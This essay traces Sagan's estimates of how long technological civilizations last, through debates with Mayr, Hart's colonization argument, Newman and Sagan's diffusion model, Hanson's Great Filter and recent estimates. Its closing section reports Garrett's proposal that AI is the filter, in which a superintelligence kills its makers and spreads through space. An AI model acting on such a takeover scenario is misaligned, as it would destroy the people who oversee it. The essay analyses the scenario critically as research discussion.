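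Human extinction alone would not justify the low figure in the *Cosmos* calculation, which requires that no other species on Earth ever builds a radio telescope. Sagan didn't expect a nuclear winter to freeze the oceans or bring on a major ice age, so it could end our civilization and still leave the Earth billions of years to produce another. In the television dream, he wondered whether reptiles might one day evolve intelligence.

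Sagan was more hopeful by the end of the decade. In a commentary that *Our Technological Adolescence* dates to the tenth-anniversary release of the series, he said that perhaps we had decided to choose life after all. But there were still some 50,000 nuclear weapons, and a tiny fraction of them could cause a nuclear winter.

### Mayr's objection and the asteroid argument

In the mid-1990s Sagan debated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence with Ernst Mayr, a leading evolutionary biologist at Harvard. Mayr mainly objected that high intelligence is extremely unlikely to evolve, but in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* he also said that all civilizations have "only a short duration". He counted at least twenty in the past 10,000 years, including the Sumerian, Egyptian, Greek and Maya, and said that only one of all these had learned to send signals into space.

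Mayr's examples show that states and cultures don't last, but they provide little evidence about whether a species loses its technology, and so about L. Nineteen of the twenty civilizations never had radio, and the twentieth still exists. When the nineteen fell, people elsewhere kept farming, writing and working metal, and later societies built on what they had learned.

Sagan first made his asteroid argument to answer Mayr's doubt that civilizations would develop radio at all. He put the chance of an impact that destroys civilization at about one in 2,000 per century. He argued that the Sumerians and Egyptians didn't last long enough to worry about this, but any long-lived civilization must find and deflect dangerous asteroids. It needs radar and radio to do that, and must keep them permanently because the impacts never stop. Natural selection would therefore remove a civilization of poets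 that never discovered radio waves.

Mayr called Sagan's argument totally unrealistic, and asked how the survivors of an impact would be selected for skill in electronics. But Sagan's argument is about which planets still have civilizations after millions of years. Those are the ones where someone built a defence in time, so the argument doesn't depend on selection among survivors. Mayr then claimed that Earth shows that civilizations are "inevitably" short-lived, which Sagan didn't address in his later replies.

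He could have answered only part of it. The asteroid argument shows that if a civilization lasts, it keeps its technology, which counts against von Hoerner's idea that many would lose interest in science and technology after about 10,000 years. It doesn't show that any civilization does last, and it adds a danger. A risk of one in 2,000 per century limits an undefended civilization to about 200,000 years on average, even if it never harms itself. If the surviving 1 per cent in *Cosmos* had no defence, N would be about 200. To last as long as its planet, a civilization would have to prevent some 50,000 impacts.

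Yet Sagan had already warned that the defence itself is dangerous. He and Steven Ostro, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had pointed out that anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto it. Sagan (1994), in *Pale Blue Dot*, gave the example of 1991OA, an asteroid about a kilometre across that will pass 4.5 million kilometres from the Earth's orbit in 2070. About 60 megatons of nuclear explosions, set off in the right way, would make it hit the Earth. He expected that within decades astronomers would have catalogued enough asteroids for someone to choose one and send it into the Earth within a year. A secretive government might tell the crew that they were deflecting the asteroid to save the world.

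Sagan's solution was to track asteroids now and wait decades, probably centuries, before learning to move them. On his figures, waiting two centuries carries about one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophic impact. The technology would therefore add more risk than it removed if the chance of misuse were above one in 2,000 per century, and he thought it was much higher. He described the choice for every civilization as "spaceflight or extinction" and saw no way to avoid developing the technology in the long run.

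The ability to move asteroids makes the high estimate in *Cosmos* harder to defend. A long-lived civilization can get rid of its nuclear weapons but not this ability, so it has the means to destroy itself for as long as it exists. To be safe, it needs not only disarmament but also institutions that prevent misuse for millions or billions of years. Sagan hoped that settling other worlds would help, because a disaster on one would spare the rest. But he also noted that the settlers would be the ones protecting the Earth from asteroids, which would give them the advantage in any serious dispute with it.

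In the same book he discussed an estimate by J. Richard Gott III, a Princeton astrophysicist, of how long humanity will last. Gott assumed only that we are unlikely to be living near the very beginning or end of our species' history, and concluded that humanity probably has between 12 years and 8 million years left. Sagan replied that our time is special because we are the first generations able to destroy ourselves and the first able to settle other planets. He therefore thought our chances of survival in the near future were worse than Gott had calculated, but that they would be better afterward if we got through it.

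## The absence of extraterrestrials and the Great Filter, 1975 to 2026

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos where everybody was. The Fermi paradox, named after him because of this question, is the conflict between the expectation that civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975) argued that we are probably alone in the Galaxy. He started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now. He imagined a civilization that sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years. The colonies then send out ships of their own. If nobody pauses between voyages, the frontier crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, and pauses as long as the voyages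 only double that time. The Galaxy is about ten billion years old, and any civilization that began expanding this way more than two million years ago should already be here.

Hart considered the possibility that civilizations destroy themselves in nuclear wars soon after discovering atomic energy. He accepted that one or two might have done so, but thought it implausible that every one of 10,000 had. He made the same objection to the idea that civilizations prefer contemplation to travel, which would have to hold for every species at every stage of its history. Self-destruction would also have to happen to every civilization, but it is a slightly better explanation because it is permanent, while a contemplative civilization could later change its mind.

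Hart concluded that a large search for radio messages was probably a waste of money. Sagan disagreed, and organized a petition for one, which 68 people signed. In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1982), he estimated that a few million dollars a year for a decade or two would pay for a search a million times more thorough than all earlier ones together. Astronomers have still listened to very little of the sky. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues cite a calculation suggesting that ruling out other civilizations from the radio search so far would be like examining a small pool's worth of seawater and deciding that the ocean has no dolphins. Radio silence is therefore weak evidence against other civilizations. Fact A is stronger evidence, because we would probably have noticed a colony on Earth.

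In the last episode of *Cosmos*, Sagan said that the lack of obvious signs of extraterrestrials makes us wonder whether civilizations like ours rush inevitably to self-destruction. He did not conclude that they do. He also imagined worlds where life never began, worlds where a cosmic catastrophe wiped it out, and worlds rich in life that had not yet produced intelligence. He thought some civilizations might have learned to live with their technology, but he then had to explain why none of them had settled on Earth.

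### Newman and Sagan's slow frontier

Sagan worked on the problem with William Newman, a colleague at Cornell. In *Galactic Civilizations*, an early version of a paper they published in 1981, Newman and Sagan (1978) argued that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed at which settlement spreads. A new colony needs time to build up enough people and wealth to launch its own ships. They gave a historical example: Phoenicians settled Carthage, Carthaginians settled ports in Iberia, Iberians reached America, and the United States now explores the solar system. Each step took centuries or millennia.

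To calculate the delay, Newman and Sagan adapted equations that biologists had used for the spread of muskrats across central Europe. In their main model, the population of each planet grows until the planet is full. Emigrants spread out by diffusion, and nearly all of them come from the frontier, because the full worlds behind it need their resources for themselves. The frontier then advances at a speed of roughly

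v = √(D × γ)

where γ is the population's annual growth rate and D measures how readily people spread. D is a sixth of the share of people who emigrate each year, multiplied by the square of the distance between habitable planets. Newman and Sagan took γ to be 0.01 per cent a year, the distance to be about 10 light-years and the emigrants to be one person in 100 million each year. For a planet with Earth's population at the time, that is one ship of about 4,000 people every century.

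With these values, the frontier advances about 4 light-years in a million years, more slowly than the Voyager spacecraft. Hart's frontier advances 100,000 light-years in the same time. A civilization would have to last about 30 million years to reach Earth from the nearest independent starting point, and would settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. With no population growth, it would need 13 billion years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give a lower minimum lifetime for the 1981 version, about three million years.

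Newman and Sagan's account works only if populations grow slowly. They borrowed an argument from von Hoerner that a population growing by 2 per cent a year and spreading at the speed of light would fill every habitable planet within about 160 light-years in 500 years. Its growth would then have to slow, since even light-speed ships couldn't reach new planets fast enough. Any society that lasts must therefore learn to control its population, whatever its biology or customs.

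The physicist Eric Jones simulated colonization and found that the frontier moved at about a tenth of the speed of the ships, fast enough that colonists would fill the Galaxy in some ten million years. The main difference from Newman and Sagan's model is that every full planet in Jones's simulation keeps sending out colonists, while in theirs only those near the frontier do.

Even if Newman and Sagan were right about that, slow expansion doesn't explain the absence of extraterrestrials under the high estimate in *Cosmos*, in which surviving civilizations last about as long as their planets and the nearest is some 200 light-years away. At 4 light-years per million years, a civilization would cross that distance in 50 million years, half of one per cent of a planet's lifetime. Newman and Sagan accepted that a billion-year-old civilization could have reached Earth, even from much farther away.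 But they argued that the motives of such an old society would have changed utterly, and that civilizations more than a million years old were unlikely to be colonial powers.

Newman and Sagan attributed the absence of young civilizations to slow growth and that of old ones to a change of motive. They suggested that people who had abolished ageing might refuse to risk an endless life on a dangerous voyage, or that a powerful civilization might forbid everyone else to settle inhabited planets. But Hart had already objected that an explanation based on motive works only if it applies to everybody. Critics now use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the assumption that all members of all species will avoid colonizing forever.

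Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues describe two further weaknesses in the model. People have usually migrated for reasons other than overcrowding, and stars move. Stars near the Sun drift at about 30 kilometres a second, or 100 light-years in a million years. That is 25 times as fast as the frontier in the 1978 version, so the stars would carry the colonies outward.

Their own simulations suggest a better explanation for the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. Some planets are unsuitable for settlers, and settlements eventually die out. The Galaxy reaches a balance between new settlements and dead ones, in which clusters of inhabited systems can persist among large empty regions. Earth might lie in one of these regions, or visitors might have lived here so long ago that geology has erased the traces. This explanation doesn't require species to agree about whether to expand, but it does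 require settlements to die out, and Sagan expected civilizations that avoided self-destruction to last for geological ages.

### Tipler's probes

The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that a civilization could launch a machine, instead of people, that would build copies of itself at each star it reached, and that the copies would spread through the Galaxy. Newman and Sagan's limit on the growth of colonies doesn't apply to such machines, because a planet doesn't have to fill up before they spread to the next star.

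Sagan and Newman replied in 1983 that such probes would be so dangerous and uncontrollable that nobody would build them. This fits poorly with Sagan's estimate that 99 per cent of civilizations are reckless enough to destroy themselves. Of the billion civilizations in *Cosmos*, that is 990 million, and only one of them would have to release a probe first. Sagan could have answered that most of them die within a century, before they can build one, but all ten million survivors would still have to refrain, and they have far longer to build one.

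### The Great Filter

Robin Hanson, an American economist, asked what the silence means for our own future. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, listed nine steps from dead matter to a civilization that spreads visibly through space:

1. A suitable star system
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA
3. Simple single cells
4. Complex single cells
5. Sexual reproduction
6. Many-celled life
7. Tool-using animals with big brains
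8. Our present stage
9. An explosion of colonization

As far as we can see, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in the observable universe has completed all nine steps. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson called whatever makes it improbable the Great Filter. Self-destruction would act between the eighth step and the ninth. If the earlier steps are easy, almost all of the filter is still ahead of us.

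Sagan had called each factor of the Drake equation a kind of filter, but the equation ends with a lifetime and has no factor for expansion. Civilizations that avoid self-destruction therefore matter much less to his argument than to Hanson's. If 1 per cent of civilizations outlived their adolescence and lasted 10,000 years, about 20 would exist at any moment, so N would still be small. But over the Galaxy's history, ten million civilizations would each have had 10,000 years to start expanding. In Hanson's argument, one successful expansion is enough, because an expanding civilization survives the loss of its home planet.

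The table takes the billion civilizations in *Cosmos* and supposes that each has the same independent chance of surviving and expanding through the Galaxy.

| Share that survive and expand | Expected number | Chance that none has |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 million | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 37 per cent |
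| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

An empty Galaxy is unsurprising only if the share of civilizations that both survive and expand is around one in a billion or less. Sagan put the share that survive at 1 per cent, so fewer than about one in ten million of those survivors can have expanded. His position therefore requires almost every survivor to stay at home, or at least never to fill the Galaxy. Hanson's requirement is stricter because he also counts colonists who could have arrived from other galaxies.

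Sagan and Newman offered a reason why civilizations that avoid self-destruction might stay at home. In a passage that Hanson quotes, they argued that a civilization with nuclear weapons must either destroy itself or lose its tendencies to territoriality and aggression, and that the change must reach every individual with very high precision. The survivors would then be the least likely to build an empire. Hanson called this kind of theory wishful thinking. He knew of no general link between being willing to settle new places and being willing to fight, and he expected evolution to restore the urge to expand wherever individuals still varied. Hanson's argument is stronger, because a society can give up war and still want more room, and Sagan himself hoped that humans would settle other worlds.

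Hanson didn't think self-destruction was the main part of the filter. He thought it possible, though unlikely, that only one world in a million at our stage escapes nuclear war or ecological disaster, and even this would leave most of the filter unexplained. His preferred account has about nine hard biological steps, a 1 per cent chance of a suitable star and a 1 per cent chance that a civilization like ours avoids destroying itself or permanently banning colonization. The last figure is close to Sagan's. Hanson could accept that 99 per cent of civilizations fail at this point because he assumed very few reach it.

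Hanson's account also weakens Sagan's main evidence that life begins easily, its early appearance on Earth. Hanson compared evolution to picking five locks by trial and error in one hour, when the locks normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare cases where all five open in time, the last two take about 0.24 hours each on average, although one is ten times as hard as the other. We could only find ourselves on a planet where every step of evolution succeeded in time, so life's early start on Earth doesn't show that the first step was easy.

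### A message and life on Mars

Sagan thought that a message from space would be a hopeful sign even before anyone decoded it, because it would show that someone had survived technological adolescence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2008 that finding even simple life on Mars would be bad news, for a reason Hanson had given ten years earlier. If life began independently on two planets in the same system, the step from dead matter to cells is probably easy, and more of the filter must lie elsewhere, perhaps ahead of us. If life had travelled from one planet to the other, we would learn little.

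Sagan and Bostrom can both be right. Suppose there are three equally likely explanations of the silence: life almost never begins, civilizations are common but destroy themselves, or they are common and survive but stay at home. Finding independent life on Mars would nearly rule out the first, raising the chance of self-destruction from a third to about half. A message from an old civilization would make the first two much less likely and the third more likely. The odds are invented, but they show why life on Mars could be frightening and a message reassuring, although both would mean that life is common.

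Hanson disagreed with Sagan about messages. He thought radio signals from extraterrestrials would be bad news, and worse the nearer their source, because they would show that reaching our stage is easy. But he worried mainly about our chances of expanding through the universe, while Sagan worried about our chances of surviving. Finding an old civilization nearby that had never left home would suggest that we are more likely to survive but less likely to expand.

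### Estimates since 2018

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the silence needs no special explanation, such as a short L. They object to multiplying single best guesses, which is what Sagan did. If each of nine factors could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, using 0.1 for all of them gives one civilization per billion stars, or 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time, because several low values sometimes occur together.

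Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with published guesses for the Drake equation. They drew a value for each factor from the literature, multiplied the values and repeated this many times. The average N was 53 million and the median was 100, but N was below one in 30 per cent of cases. Even someone who trusted the field's mostly optimistic guesses should therefore think there is about a one in three chance that we are alone in the Galaxy.

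Sandberg and colleagues' own estimates of the uncertainty span about eight powers of ten for L and at least 200 powers of ten for the fraction of planets on which life begins. Sagan had set that fraction at 1 and treated L as the great unknown. The figure of 200 depends on very speculative limits to how slowly chemistry could produce life, but the result they drew from the literature does not depend on it. They also note that even if 99 per cent of other civilizations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the paradox. They conclude that the silence gives no good reason for pessimism about human survival. This removes one argument for a short L but has no bearing on the dangers Sagan saw in weapons.

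Others still infer a short lifetime from the silence. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy* (February 2026), Rahvar and Rouhani put L at no more than about 5,000 years. They assume a million habitable planets, each of which supports life for five billion years and produces exactly one technological civilization in that time. N is then L divided by 5,000, and it can't exceed one if we are alone.

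The limit falls in proportion as the assumed number of habitable planets rises. Rahvar and Rouhani consider anywhere from 100,000 to ten million such planets plausible, which gives limits from 50,000 years down to 500. If only one planet in 100 produced a technological civilization, a million planets would allow an L of 500,000 years. They present the result as a constraint, not a prediction, and concede that civilizations lasting up to about 100,000 years could coexist without finding each other. Silence therefore doesn't show that N is at most one, which the 5,000-year limit requires.

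They also overstate what radio searches can show when they describe our view of the Galaxy as a complete census of the past 100,000 years. We see each star at only one moment in its past. If a civilization 1,000 light-years away stopped transmitting 50,000 years ago, its last signal passed us 49,000 years ago.

Even if the limit is right, it applies to the mean lifetime, L. If L were 5,000 years, 1 per cent of civilizations could last nearly 500,000 years while the rest died within a century. But only about one in 200,000 could last a billion years, far fewer than Sagan's 1 per cent.

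In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer at Manchester, proposes AI as a filter that would apply to every technical species, much as Sotos proposed biotechnology. He expects rival groups to use AI as a weapon, perhaps setting off a nuclear war, and expects a later superintelligence to have little reason to keep its makers alive. A species spread over several planets might survive, but he thinks AI advances much faster than space travel. He therefore puts L at 100 to 200 years. His other factors multiply to 0.01, a tenth of Sagan's figure, so N is one or two.

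Garrett shows that this is consistent with the failure to detect other civilizations, but a Galaxy in which life hardly ever begins would also be consistent with it. He bases his range for L on a judgment about how soon AI becomes dangerous and how long it takes to settle other planets, and no observation of other civilizations supports that range.

AI is also hard to use as the Great Filter because a superintelligence that kills its makers and survives can spread through space itself. Garrett says machines would be especially well suited to this. To explain the silence, the disaster must usually destroy the machines too, or leave them with no wish to expand. On his figures, one civilization arises every century, or about 100 million over ten billion years. For the Galaxy to look as empty as it does, at most about one of them can have produced people or machines that went on to fill it.
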